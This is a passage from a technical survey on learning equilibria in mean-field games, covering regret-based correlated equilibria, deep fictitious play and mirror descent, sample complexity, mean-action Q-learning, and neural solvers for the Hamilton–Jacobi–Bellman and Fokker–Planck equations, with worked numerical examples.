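Regret, the measure from the previous section, provides the link with learning. Suppose a learning algorithm runs for $K$ rounds, and the mediator picks one of those rounds at random and recommends the policies used in it. A player who instead commits to a fixed policy gains, on average, at most the average regret. Standard algorithms make the average regret shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ whatever the crowds do, because a player's payoff against a fixed crowd is linear in how they mix the available policies. The rounds therefore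 form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium even if the policies never converge.

When a rock–paper–scissors population cycles forever under mirror descent, the cycle is a coarse correlated equilibrium but not a correlated equilibrium. A player told to play rock can infer that rock is probably popular at that moment, and should play paper instead. Reaching a correlated equilibrium requires a stronger learning rule, one that leaves players with no regret about any particular recommendation.

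Mean-field PSRO can use such rules to solve the restricted game. Muller and colleagues also improve the result by replacing the equal weights on the rounds with weights from a linear program. If the payoff estimates contain errors of at most $\delta$, the new weights increase a player's regret by at most $4\delta$.

On two small one-shot games, the method found Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria to within numerical precision after a few rounds. Mirror descent matched it on one of these games but failed on the other, a biased version of rock–paper–scissors, and fictitious play did poorly on both. On two larger games with movement, the gain from disobeying the mediator fell to about 0.1, but the method's search for a Nash equilibrium was much slower than mirror descent or fictitious play.

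*Learning Correlated Equilibria in Mean-Field Games* shows that the mediator's recommendations also work in finite populations. Under suitable conditions, one of $N$ players can gain at most order $1/\sqrt N$ by ignoring them. However, these equilibria describe a population only if something coordinates it, such as a navigation app or a public signal. The learning rules also do not find the equilibrium that is best for the players, which is NP-hard in general.

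## How are equilibria learned from experience instead of a known model?

Most of the algorithms described so far use formulas for the rewards $r_t$ and the transition probabilities $P_t$, but these are often unavailable. A traffic simulator, for example, can simulate a morning of driving without an equation for how long a car waits at a junction. The learning algorithm then has only samples to work from, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state.

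In every round, the algorithm has to estimate action values from samples by reinforcement learning, as in the advertising auction, instead of working backwards through known probabilities. It also has to estimate the mean field, usually by simulating many agents and counting how many are in each state. In their survey, Laurière and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "learning", both of which apply here. In game theory, it means that players adjust their behaviour until it settles at an equilibrium, while in machine learning it means that a program improves with data.

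Success also becomes harder to measure. Exploitability is the amount a player could gain by switching from the current policy to the best deviation, but reinforcement learning may find only a weaker deviation. The estimate is then too low, and the policy looks closer to equilibrium than it is.

### How much control over the crowd?

Results differ in what they assume the learner can do with the population. Suppose a learner does not know the rewards on the two roads. The strongest assumption is a simulator that accepts any mean field, so the learner can set the share on A to 0.6 and observe the reward for a driver on A. GMF-Q, the algorithm from the advertising auction, needs such a simulator because it rounds the population to a point on a grid. Fictitious play needs one when the population affects how agents move, because the average of past population paths may then be a path that no policy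 produces.

In a more realistic simulator, the learner chooses one policy for the population and another for a single player, and the simulator computes the resulting crowd. For example, the learner can find that a driver who always takes A receives 0.7 when everyone else tosses a coin. This is enough for mirror descent, which only evaluates a policy against the crowd that the policy itself produces. Huang, He and Krause (2024) use this kind of access in *Model-Based RL for Mean-Field Games is not Statistically Harder...* and consider it reasonable when a central controller can set the policies of all $N$ players.

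The weakest assumption is that the learner has only a single continuing run, which it can neither restart nor rearrange. It must then learn the rewards, the transitions and the mean field from one agent's trajectory. In a stationary game this is possible if everyone uses the same policy and no agent gets stuck, because the share of time that one agent spends in a state approaches the share of the population there. Zaman and colleagues published an algorithm in 2023 that learns from one trajectory. In a finite-horizon game, the mean field can change at each time step and an agent visits only one state per step, so estimating the mean field takes many agents or many repetitions.

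### A summary network for fictitious play

When there are too many states for a table, deep Q-learning applies the Q-learning update to a neural network. In finite-horizon games, the network takes the time step, the state and the action as inputs. The player does not need to see the mean field, because it affects the player only through the rewards and movements the player experiences.

Fictitious play then needs the average of many past best responses, which averaging the networks' weights does not give. One could keep every past network and draw one at random for each player, but the collection grows with every round. Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, train a single summary network $\bar\pi$ instead. Each round has four steps:

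1. Generate the population path under the current summary network.
2. Train a best response to that path with deep Q-learning.
3. Let the best response play, and add the states it visits and the actions it takes to a memory.
4. Retrain the summary network to predict the actions in the memory, by minimizing the average of $-\log\bar\pi(a \mid t,s)$.

The loss in the fourth step is minimized when the network gives each action a probability equal to its frequency in the memory for that state. These frequencies weight each past policy by how often it reached the state, as fictitious play requires. At the junction from the earlier example, the memory would hold four left turns for every right turn, so the network would learn the correct probability of 0.8 for turning left.

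The memory grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but nobody needs it after training.

### Accumulating action values inside one network

Mirror descent adds up action values over rounds, and there is no simple way to add neural networks either. However, the current policy already contains the total, since it is the softmax of everything accumulated so far. With step size $1/\tau$, the mirror-descent update is

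$$\pi^{k+1}_t(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi^k_t(a \mid s)\,e^{Q^k_t(s,a)/\tau}.$$

This equals a softmax, at temperature $\tau$, of the modified value $\tilde Q_t = Q^k_t + \tau\log\pi^k_t$. A network that learns $\tilde Q$ directly therefore performs the accumulation without storing or adding anything. This is the Munchausen trick, which Vieillard and colleagues introduced in 2020 for single-agent problems.

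To train the network, Laurière and colleagues move its output for a sampled state $s$ and action $a$ towards the target

$$r + \alpha\tau\log\pi^k_t(a \mid s) + \sum_{a'}\pi^k_{t+1}(a' \mid s')\bigl[\tilde Q_{t+1}(s',a') - \tau\log\pi^k_{t+1}(a' \mid s')\bigr],$$

where $s'$ is the sampled next state and $\alpha$ is 1 for now. The first logarithm carries the old total forward. The second removes the corresponding term from the next state's value, so that it does not count twice. In contrast to ordinary deep Q-learning, the target averages over next actions instead of taking the best one.

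On the two roads with $\tau = 1$, the first round gives A a modified value of $0.7 + \ln 0.5 = 0.007$ and B a value of $0.5 + \ln 0.5 = -0.193$. The softmax puts 55% of drivers on A in this round and 57.5% in the next, the same shares as in ordinary mirror descent. Laurière and colleagues prove that the two methods produce the same policies in every round when there is no approximation error.

The exact version can become unstable because the probability of a bad action goes to zero, so its logarithm falls without limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting earns a reward 1 higher than cooperating, the logarithmic term for cooperating is about −1,000 after 1,000 rounds. A network then has to represent very large numbers to choose between actions whose rewards differ by 1.

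Setting $\alpha$ slightly below 1 keeps the numbers bounded because old values fade. The method then solves a game with an entropy bonus of strength $(1-\alpha)\tau$, which brings back the smoothing bias. With $\tau = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.9$, the share on A settles at 0.583 instead of 0.6. This is the smoothed equilibrium at temperature 0.1, which plain softmax iteration could not reach without damping. With this method, each round multiplies a small error by about 0.41, so it converges quickly.

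### Tests on five small games

Laurière and colleagues compared the two methods with deep versions of repeated best response, policy iteration and Boltzmann iteration.

| Game | Size | Time steps | What players want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic | 2 states | 50 | avoid infection and the cost of distancing |
| Gathering | 100 positions | 10 | stay near the average position without moving much |
| Four rooms | 10 × 10 grid | 40 | avoid crowds |
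| Maze | 20 × 20 grid | 100 | reach a target, avoid crowds and avoid moving through dense cells |
| Chase | 5 × 5 grid, 3 populations | 10 | catch one population, escape another and avoid their own |

Deep mirror descent reached the lowest exploitability in all five games. Deep fictitious play also beat the three baselines in the epidemic, the gathering game, the four rooms and the chase. The epidemic result is the most surprising, because the crowd affects movement in that game and the convergence proofs do not apply.

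The experiments by Laurière and colleagues are good evidence that networks can take over the averaging and summing, but they do not include a game that only a network could solve. The games are small enough to solve with tables. The maze has 40,000 combinations of position and time, whereas exact mirror descent has handled a game with billions of states. In the gathering game, the exact method reached an exploitability of $10^{-12}$ and served as the benchmark for the network. The results are also limited because the researchers tuned every method and plotted its best run, and tuning requires computing exploitability exactly.

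### Continuous positions and local crowding

On a grid, the density at a point is the share of agents in its cell. In continuous space, a finite sample of agents has no density at a point, but congestion often depends on that density. The usual remedy is to blur each simulated agent into a small Gaussian bump and add up the bumps. This changes the game, because players then respond to the average density around them instead of the density at their exact position.

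Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, learn the density with a conditional normalizing flow. This network turns a draw $z$ from a standard Gaussian into a position $x = f(z,t)$ through a chain of invertible steps that depend on the time $t$. Since each step is invertible, the density follows from the change-of-variables formula,

$$p(x \mid t) = p_0\bigl(f^{-1}(x,t)\bigr)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(x,t)}{\partial x}\right|,$$

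where $p_0$ is the Gaussian density. For example, if $f(z) = 0.5 + 0.1z$, positions crowd into a range a tenth as wide, so the density at 0.5 is ten times the Gaussian's peak of 0.399, or 3.99.

DEDA-FP is a fictitious-play algorithm that uses three networks. The first learns a best response with standard reinforcement-learning algorithms for continuous actions, the second summarizes past best responses, and the third, a normalizing flow, models how the population is distributed when agents follow that summary. The algorithm was tested on a beach bar on a line, a game of gathering near a target, and a four-rooms game set in a continuous square. In the four-rooms game, the flow generated 5,000 trajectories of 20 steps more than ten times as fast as simulating the agents. Exploitability was about the same as for two simpler versions without the flow, so the flow's benefits were speed and access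 to the population density.

The summary network outputs a single Gaussian over actions for each state and time, so it cannot represent equilibria in which players at the same point split in two directions. If half the past best responses are to move left by 0.3 and half are to move right by 0.3, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean zero, and its most likely action is to stay put.

Magnino and colleagues bound exploitability by the errors of the three networks, but they multiply errors in the best response by weights that grow with the number of rounds, as in the analysis by Elie and colleagues. They also measure the summary's error against the unweighted average of past policies, which generally does not reproduce the average population path, so the error term can be positive even when the summary is perfectly trained.

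### Learning which features of the crowd matter

A network that takes the whole mean field as input has one number to read for each combination of state and action. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* replaces the mean field by a short list of averages,

$$m = \sum_{s,a}\nu(s,a)\,f(s,a),$$

where the function $f$ lists the features of a state and action that matter to others. The learner does not know $f$ and has to find it in a fixed set of logs, without a simulator. Each log contains one player's trajectory and a random sample of $K$ members of the population at every step.

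The test is a one-step routing game. Drivers travel from one of five origins to one of five destinations, through one of four nodes in each of two intermediate layers. This gives 25 states and 16 actions, so the mean field has 400 shares, one for each state-action pair. But delays depend only on the traffic on each of the 56 road segments.

The experiment compared ways of describing the crowd to a neural network that predicts rewards. It then solved the game using each network's predicted rewards and measured exploitability with the true rewards. With 200,000 logs and samples of 1,024 drivers, the learned features gave better predictions and lower exploitability than ignoring the crowd, averaging the drivers' raw descriptions, or using all 400 shares. Only networks that received the true segment loads did better.

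Averaging raw descriptions loses information about combinations. If half the drivers start at each of two origins and half go through each of two first nodes, the averages are the same whether or not the two streams cross, although the traffic uses different road segments. Applying $f$ to each driver before averaging preserves the information about combinations. The 400 shares contain all the information, but 1,024 sampled drivers provide fewer than three drivers per share on average, compared with about 55 per road segment. With one sampled driver per log, there is nothing to average, and the advantage of the learned features disappeared.

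The accompanying theorem covers games with many steps. For $n$ logs and population samples of size $K$, the excess exploitability shrinks like $1/\sqrt n + 1/\sqrt K$, so even unlimited logs cannot make up for small population samples. The logs must be informative about some near-equilibrium policy and one good response to it, but they need not cover every possible deviation. The theorem's algorithm is infeasible to run because it searches over all policies and all plausible models, so the experiment tested only the feature learning.

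### How many samples does learning take?

Theorists measure the efficiency of learning by how fast the number of samples needed grows as the permitted error $\epsilon$ shrinks. Yardim and colleagues list three such results for stationary games. Q-learning, as analysed by Anahtarci and colleagues in 2022, needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4|A|}$ samples. The algorithm of Zaman and colleagues needs $\epsilon^{-4}$, and a method in which $N$ agents learn together needs $\epsilon^{-2}$.

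| Order | Error 0.1 | Error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 | 10,000 |
| $\epsilon^{-4}$ | 10,000 | 100 million |
| $\epsilon^{-4\lvert A\rvert}$, five actions | $10^{20}$ | $10^{40}$ |

These figures leave out constants, which can be large. All three results assume entropy regularization or something similar, and that under any fixed policy the population moves towards the same distribution wherever it starts. Their errors are distances from the smoothed equilibrium, so more samples do not remove the bias from smoothing. In the two-road example at temperature 0.1, an exploitability of 0.014 would remain after any amount of data.

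Huang and colleagues remove both assumptions. They consider finite-horizon games in which rewards and transitions change at a bounded rate with the crowd. The learner knows the rewards and has a set $\mathcal M$ of candidate models for the transitions, one of which is correct. It needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-2}$ trajectories, multiplied by factors for the horizon, the logarithm of the number of candidates, and the difficulty of the single-agent problem. With finitely many states and actions, this last factor is at most $|S||A|$.

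The algorithm removes candidate models in rounds. It looks for a population policy on which the candidates disagree, collects trajectories of single players in the resulting population, and discards the candidates that fit the data badly. If the candidates mostly agree under every policy, the algorithm constructs a "bridge policy", an approximate equilibrium of a typical candidate. Either this policy is also an approximate equilibrium of the true game, or the new data eliminate at least half the remaining candidates. A million candidates therefore need at most about 21 rounds, each comparable to a single-agent learning problem.

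This works because the learner does not have to know how the game behaves under every possible distribution of players. If two models make nearly the same predictions for any single player while everyone else plays an equilibrium of one model, that equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the other. In the two-road example, checking the 60–40 split only requires knowing each road's payoff at that split. A planner who wants the best average payoff has to compare different splits, and Huang and colleagues prove that learning the planner's solution can take a number of samples exponential in the number of states.

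If the candidates include every possible dependence on the mean field, the logarithm of their number can be exponential in $|S||A|$. Needing few samples also does not make the computation fast, because the bridge policy comes from a search over a fine grid of all policies. The theorem is therefore compatible with the PPAD-completeness of these games. The constants are also large. For ten states, five actions, five time steps, a million candidates, rewards that change no faster than the crowd, and an error of 0.1, the expression in the bound is in the tens of trillions. Huang and colleagues instead tested a less demanding heuristic on an artificial game.

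### Learning by the players themselves

Commuters have no simulator and no central controller. If each one uses single-agent reinforcement learning, they treat the others as part of the environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that this is valid only while the others' policies stay fixed, so it fails when everyone learns at once. One remedy is for all players to keep their policies fixed while they estimate action values, then update their policies together.

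*Policy Mirror Ascent for Efficient and Independent Learning in Mean Field Games* (2022) proves that $N$ agents can learn without a simulator of the population. The agents estimate action values along a single run of the $N$-player game, moving each estimate towards the observed reward plus the estimated value of what follows. They then shift their policies towards actions with higher values. With order $\epsilon^{-2}$ samples, they get within $\epsilon$ of the regularized equilibrium, plus an error of order $1/\sqrt N$ because the population is finite. The guarantee also covers agents who learn independently.

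The contraction assumption matters because the run cannot be restarted, so the effect of the population's starting point must fade before the estimates are useful. The $1/\sqrt N$ term puts a floor on the error, which is of order 0.1 with 100 agents and does not fall with a longer run. One-shot games have no movement whose effects must fade, and Yardim and colleagues list a result of order $\epsilon^{-2}$ that needs only monotone rewards that change at a bounded rate.

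### Averaging the neighbours' actions

A different method has a similar name. Yaodong Yang and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's action value normally depends on the actions of all the others. With ten neighbours and five actions each, there are almost ten million combinations. Their method replaces the combination by the neighbours' average action,

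$$Q^j(s, a^j, a^{-j}) \approx Q^j(s, a^j, \bar a^j),$$

where $a^{-j}$ is the list of the others' actions and $\bar a^j$ is, for discrete actions, the fraction of neighbours who choose each one. Five fractions replace the ten million combinations.

Replacing the neighbours' individual actions with their average is exact if it never matters which neighbour does what. In a battle it does matter, because five attackers at close range are more dangerous than five at a distance. The approximation simplifies the model of a finite group of agents who respond to their neighbours' actions. It is not derived by letting the population grow without limit, and the average action need not be the one an equilibrium policy would produce.

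The best-known test of mean-action Q-learning is a battle between two armies of 64 agents on a grid, in which it beat independent Q-learners. A high win rate shows that the mean-action input helps against those opponents, but it does not measure distance from equilibrium. When Guo and colleagues measured the gain from deviating in the advertising auction, mean-action Q-learning did worse than GMF-Q.

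*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Shan Yang, 2026) argues that the average action is undefined when some agents are idle, as in traffic, where most drivers are between decisions. Substituting each idle agent's last action introduces a bias that does not shrink as the population grows. Yang returns to the distribution of agents over states, which is defined whether or not they act. At each step, the agents who act move according to the policy, and the rest drift according to a separate rule.

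Under monotonicity and smoothness conditions, Yang proves that this model has a unique equilibrium and that a player in the $N$-agent game can gain at most on the order of $1/\sqrt N$ by deviating from it. In a resource-selection game and a queueing game, the learning algorithm performed almost equally well whether one agent or all of them acted at each step.

### Observing only part of the population

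Even a population histogram requires knowing every agent's state. *Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) studies a coordinator that can observe only $k$ of $n$ agents at each step, such as a controller with limited bandwidth directing a swarm of robots. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the coordinator's policy using only $k$ sampled agents while the agents' shared policy stays fixed, and then improves the agents' policy while the coordinator's stays fixed.

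The procedure reaches an approximate Nash equilibrium with an error of order $1/\sqrt k$, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of agents observed. Observing 100 agents therefore gives an error of order 0.1 in a population of a thousand or a million. Anand and Karmarkar emphasize that with $k$ of order $\log n$, where $n$ is the population size, the number of samples needed grows only polylogarithmically with $n$. The resulting approximation is coarse, since for a million agents $\log n$ is about 14 and $1/\sqrt{14}$ is about 0.27.

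The convergence proof depends on the coordinator and the agents maximizing the same total reward. Every improvement by either side then raises that reward, so the process cannot cycle. At the equilibrium, neither side can raise the reward alone, but the best joint policy may do better. The result does not cover non-cooperative settings, such as drivers who compete for the same road.

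## How do neural networks solve the continuous-time equations?

Drones, pedestrians and traders can adjust their movements at any moment. The founders of the field modeled such agents in continuous time, with a pair of partial differential equations. Neural networks can solve these equations even when describing each agent takes many numbers, a case older numerical methods can't handle.

### The two equations

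Work in continuous time usually minimizes costs instead of maximizing rewards. An agent at position $x$ in $d$-dimensional space chooses a velocity $v$, and random noise of strength $\nu$ also pushes it around. Per unit of time it pays $\tfrac12|v|^2$ for moving and $f(x,\rho_t)$ for being at $x$ when the population has density $\rho_t$. At the end it pays $g(x,\rho_T)$. Let $\phi(x,t)$ be the lowest expected cost from time $t$ onwards. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation describes how it changes:

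$$-\partial_t\phi = f(x,\rho_t) + \nu\Delta\phi - \tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2, \qquad \phi(x,T) = g(x,\rho_T).$$

The left side is the rate at which the remaining cost falls. On the right, $f$ is the cost of the current position. The Laplacian $\Delta\phi$ measures how $\phi$ curves, and the term $\nu\Delta\phi$ is positive where random pushes raise the remaining cost on average. The gradient $\nabla\phi$ points towards higher remaining cost, so the best velocity is $-\nabla\phi$. Moving at that velocity adds a cost of $\tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2$ and lowers the remaining cost by $|\nabla\phi|^2$, for a net reduction of $\tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2$.

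The Fokker–Planck equation moves the population forward when everyone steers this way:

$$\partial_t\rho = \nu\Delta\rho + \nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\phi), \qquad \rho(x,0) = \rho_0(x).$$

Here $\nu\Delta\rho$ spreads the population out, as heat spreads through metal, and $\nabla\cdot(\rho\nabla\phi)$ carries people along at velocity $-\nabla\phi$.

The two equations cannot be solved in one pass because each requires the other's solution at every time. The equation for $\phi$ is solved backward from time $T$, and the equation for the density $\rho$ is solved forward from time 0. Alternating between them is repeated best response, which may not converge.

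### A game with an exact solution

Suppose agents on a line pay $\tfrac12(x-m_t)^2$ for their distance from the population mean $m_t$, with no terminal cost. Try $\phi = \tfrac12 a(t)(x-m_t)^2 + c(t)$. The best velocity is then $-a(t)(x-m_t)$, which averages to zero over the population, so the mean never moves. Putting $\phi$ into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation and matching terms gives

$$a' = a^2 - 1, \quad a(T) = 0, \qquad c' = -\nu a, \quad c(T) = 0.$$

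The solution is $a(t) = \tanh(T-t)$ and $c(t) = \nu\ln\cosh(T-t)$. With $T = 1$, an agent that is one unit above the mean at time $t$ steers back at speed 0.76 if $t = 0$ and 0.46 if $t = 0.5$. At $t = 1$ it does not steer, because it has no time left to benefit. Without noise, every agent finishes at 65% of its starting distance from the mean.

The game is not monotone, because agents prefer to be near one another, but this equilibrium is still unique. Repeated best response also finds it. If agents start with a wrong forecast of the mean's path, each round multiplies the forecast's root-mean-square error by at most $1/(1+(\pi/2T)^2)$, which is 0.29 for $T=1$ and 0.98 for $T=10$. Unlike in the two-road example, the best response varies smoothly with the crowd, because the cost of movement is quadratic.

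Any numerical method should reproduce this solution, but doing so does not prove that the method solves games. A planner minimizing the average cost would choose the same steering, because a small shift in the mean leaves the average squared distance from it unchanged. A harder test replaces $m_t$ by $\tfrac12 m_t$ in the cost. If the mean starts at 1 and $T=1$, the mean falls to 0.79 in the game but only to 0.89 under the planner.

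### Why grids fail

Traditional methods store $\phi$ and $\rho$ at the points of a grid. With 100 points per coordinate, a position on a plane needs 10,000 points, and a position in space needs a million. A quadcopter's state has 12 coordinates: three for position, three for orientation and six for their rates of change. Even with ten points per coordinate, the grid has $10^{12}$ points, and storing $\phi$ at one moment takes 8 terabytes.

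A neural network can instead represent $\phi$ as a formula with adjustable weights. A computer can evaluate the formula and its derivatives at any point, so a solver needs only a sample of points.

### Penalizing errors in the equations

The deep Galerkin method, which Sirignano and Spiliopoulos introduced in 2018, uses one network for $\phi$ and another for $\rho$. It samples points in space and time and computes the residual of each equation, meaning the left side minus the right side. Training minimizes

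$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[R_\phi^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[R_\rho^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\phi(x,T)-g)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(\rho(x,0)-\rho_0)^2\bigr],$$

where $R_\phi$ and $R_\rho$ are the two residuals. This loss is zero at an exact solution.

In the solvable game, suppose the network learns $a(t) = T-t$ instead of the correct $\tanh(T-t)$. For an agent one unit from the mean, with $c(t)$ chosen to match, the residual is $\tfrac12(T-t)^2$. With $T=1$, the residual is 0.5 at $t=0$, where the steering is too strong by 0.24, and 0.005 at $t=0.9$, where the steering is almost right.

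The density is harder to learn than the value function. In 100 dimensions, the density of a standard Gaussian is about $10^{-40}$ at its peak. A network that returns $\rho = 0$ everywhere satisfies the Fokker–Planck equation exactly and misses the starting density by at most about $10^{-40}$, so the loss barely penalizes it for removing the whole population. A solver can instead learn the logarithm of the density, or generate samples of agents without computing a density.

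Carmona and Laurière (2019), in *Convergence Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms*, apply the deep Galerkin method to stationary games. *A Machine Learning Framework for Solving High-Dimensional Mean Field Game* (Ruthotto, Osher and colleagues, 2019) reports that early machine-learning solvers reached four dimensions. The theory guarantees that some sufficiently large network makes the loss small, but it does not establish how large the network must be or whether training will find it. *Convergence of the Deep Galerkin Method for Finite State Mean Field Control* (2024) proves a convergence theorem for the planner's problem with finitely many states. Its loss is the largest residual at any point instead of an average, and its constants grow with the number of states and the horizon.

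### Following simulated agents

Another approach tracks the remaining cost along the path of a simulated agent. Let $X_t$ be the agent's position and $Y_t = \phi(X_t,t)$. If the agent steers optimally, then

$$dX_t = -\nabla\phi\,dt + \sqrt{2\nu}\,dW_t, \qquad dY_t = -\bigl(\tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2 + f\bigr)dt + Z_t\cdot dW_t,$$

where $W_t$ is the random noise and $Z_t = \sqrt{2\nu}\,\nabla\phi$. The remaining cost falls by whatever the agent pays and also responds to each random push. The position is known at the start and the remaining cost at the end, where $Y_T = g$, so these are called forward–backward stochastic equations.

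The deep BSDE method (for "backward stochastic differential equation") turns the final condition into a loss. One network proposes $Y_0$ from the starting position, and others propose $Z$ at each time step. The computer simulates many agents together, estimates the population from them, and trains the networks to minimize

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|Y_T - g(X_T,\rho_T)\bigr|^2.$$

In the solvable game with $T=1$ and $\nu = 0.125$, the correct $Y_0$ for an agent one unit from the mean is 0.435. If the network outputs 0.535 and everything else is correct, every path ends with a mismatch of 0.1, so the loss is 0.01. An error in $Z$ produces a mismatch that varies from path to path, and no choice of $Y_0$ can remove it.

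Germain, Mikael and Warin adapted the method to mean-field games and mean-field control in *Numerical resolution of McKean-Vlasov FBSDEs using neural networks* (2019). *Neural networks-based algorithms for stochastic control and PDEs in finance* (2021) reports that they solved examples in ten dimensions.

Hu and Laurière (2023), in *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games*, report errors for a related finite game in which ten banks steer their reserves towards the average. Each round of fictitious play uses deep BSDE to compute the banks' best responses. The relative squared error was 4.6% for the values and 0.2% for their gradients, which corresponds to typical errors of about 21% and 4.5% of the quantities' own variation. The gradient error matters more because the gradients determine how the banks steer their reserves. Han, Hu and Long proved that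 this procedure converges to the Nash equilibrium if every best response is exact, and they bounded the numerical error of the deep BSDE step.

### One objective for potential games

In continuous time, an equilibrium of a potential game can be found by minimizing the total cost of movement, plus a potential $\mathcal F(\rho_t)$ for the crowd integrated over time, plus a potential $\mathcal G(\rho_T)$ at the end.

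Ruthotto and colleagues use one network, for $\phi$, and consider games without noise. They draw starting points from $\rho_0$ and let each agent move at velocity $-\nabla\phi$. Along a path $z(t)$ that starts at $x$, the density is

$$\rho(z(t),t) = \rho_0(x)\,e^{-\ell(t)}, \qquad \ell' = -\Delta\phi, \quad \ell(0) = 0.$$

In the solvable game without noise, $\Delta\phi = \tanh(T-t)$, so with $T=1$ the density around each agent rises by a factor of 1.54, which agrees with distances shrinking to 65% of their initial values. The loss is the average cost along the paths plus a penalty for violating the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation on them. The penalty improved training considerably. Without it, some runs failed to bring agents to the target distribution, and quadrupling the number of time steps gave worse results than adding the penalty.

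Ruthotto and colleagues solved problems with up to 100 dimensions. In one, agents start in eight clusters on a circle and gather at the center. The transport cost was 9.99 in two dimensions and 10.1 in 10, 50 and 100 dimensions. The costs are expected to be similar because the clusters differ only in the first two coordinates. In a second test, where a crowd walks around an obstacle, the penalty term rose from 0.23 in two dimensions to 1.21 in 50, so the networks satisfied the equation less well as the dimension grew. In two dimensions, the results were comparable to those of a grid solver with a convergence proof, but the neural method has no such proof.

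Lin, Fung and colleagues (2020), in *Alternating the Population and Control Neural Networks*, add noise and avoid densities along paths. Their method, APAC-Net, treats the Fokker–Planck equation as a constraint on the objective and $\phi$ as the price of violating it. After some rearrangement, the problem is to minimize over $\rho$ and maximize over $\phi$ the expression

$$\int_0^T\!\!\int\bigl(\partial_t\phi + \nu\Delta\phi - \tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2\bigr)\rho\,dx\,dt + \int_0^T\!\mathcal F(\rho_t)\,dt + \mathcal G(\rho_T) + \int\phi(x,0)\rho_0\,dx - \int\phi(x,T)\rho_T\,dx.$$

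Each integral over $\rho$ is an average over agents, so samples are enough. One network represents $\phi$. The other takes a starting position $z$ and a time $t$ and returns the position at that time. With $T=1$, the formulas

$$\phi(x,t) = (1-t)\,N_1(x,t) + t\,g(x), \qquad G(z,t) = (1-t)\,z + t\,N_2(z,t)$$

build in the final value and the starting distribution, so training does not have to enforce them. The networks train in alternation, as in a generative adversarial network, where one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The population network moves agents to lower the average of $\partial_t\phi + \nu\Delta\phi - \tfrac12|\nabla\phi|^2 + f$. The value network raises the whole expression and also pays a penalty wherever the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation fails.

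Lin and colleagues ran APAC-Net in 2, 50 and 100 dimensions on crowds that avoid obstacles, congestion and bottlenecks. The paths looked alike in all three cases, but here too only the first two coordinates affect the obstacles and the congestion. The runs therefore show that the method works when 98 of the 100 coordinates are nearly irrelevant, but not that it can handle agents who interact through all 100.

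Lin and colleagues also compared the method with an exact solution in the same three dimensions. The test game penalizes agents for distance from the origin and for local density, and the plotted errors fell during training. But congestion weakens the steering by only about 5%, so a solver that left it out would still come close to the correct steering. The quadcopter game has twelve interacting coordinates and is more realistic, but it has no exact solution. Lin and colleagues leave open whether training converges, and their method covers only potential games.

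### More dimensions and fewer assumptions

Computing $\Delta\phi$ requires a second derivative for each coordinate, which takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. *Deep Policy Iteration for High-Dimensional Mean-Field Games with Regenerative Reformulation* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that avoids computing these derivatives and simulating whole paths in every round. The method keeps a pool of about a million agents, each with its own position and clock. Each round moves a tenth of them forward by one small time step $h$, and an agent that reaches time $T$ returns to a random starting position. Over many rounds, the pool comes to represent the population at all times at once.

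If $\phi$ is the correct value of the current policy, the quantity

$$h\,\bigl(\tfrac12|v|^2 + f\bigr) + \phi(X_{t+h},t+h) - \phi(X_t,t)$$

averages to approximately zero for agents at any position and time. Checking every position separately would require many simulated steps from each, so an adversarial network looks for weights that make a weighted average over the pool differ from zero. The value network learns to bring all such averages to zero, while a third network learns the velocity that minimizes the plain average.

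Fang and colleagues solved a linear-quadratic game in 10,000 dimensions in 88 minutes on eight graphics processors. The crowd cost in that test is divided by the number of dimensions, so agents barely steer at equilibrium. With $T=1$, an agent initially steers back towards the mean at about 0.0002 times its distance from it. An agent that never steered would incur almost the same cost, so a small error in cost is weak evidence that the policy is accurate. Fang and colleagues also compare the learned value function with the exact one, which is more informative. They started the algorithm from a population far from equilibrium, so it also had to find the equilibrium population.

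Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *High-dimensional Mean-Field Games by Particle-based Flow Matching*, drop the requirement of a potential but consider only movement without noise. Each round simulates agents, holds the crowd's costs fixed, and nudges every path towards lower cost. It then trains a velocity network on the nudged paths $X_t$ by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\,\bigl|v_\theta(X_t,t) - \partial_t X_t\bigr|^2.$$

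Where paths cross, the network learns the average velocity. If equal numbers of agents pass through a point at velocities $+1$ and $-1$, the learned velocity is zero. The density evolves in the same way, but the average cost of movement there falls from one half to zero.

In a two-dimensional game without a potential, the error in the optimality conditions fell to about 0.1. Yu and colleagues also used the method to turn pictures of handbags into shoes. It scored 12.44 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, against 12.34 for the best rival, but image quality does not measure distance from equilibrium. The proven convergence rates apply only when the costs do not depend on the crowd, which makes the problem one of single-agent control, and convergence for actual games remains an open question.

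### Solving a family of games with one network

These solvers have to start again whenever the costs or the starting population change. Operator learning trains a network on many games so that it maps the description of a game directly to its equilibrium. If the running cost in the solvable game includes $\tfrac{k}{2}(x-m_t)^2$, the equilibrium steering is $-\sqrt{k}\tanh(\sqrt{k}\,(T-t))$ times $x-m_t$. A network could learn this formula from solved examples and then apply it to a new $k$ without retraining.

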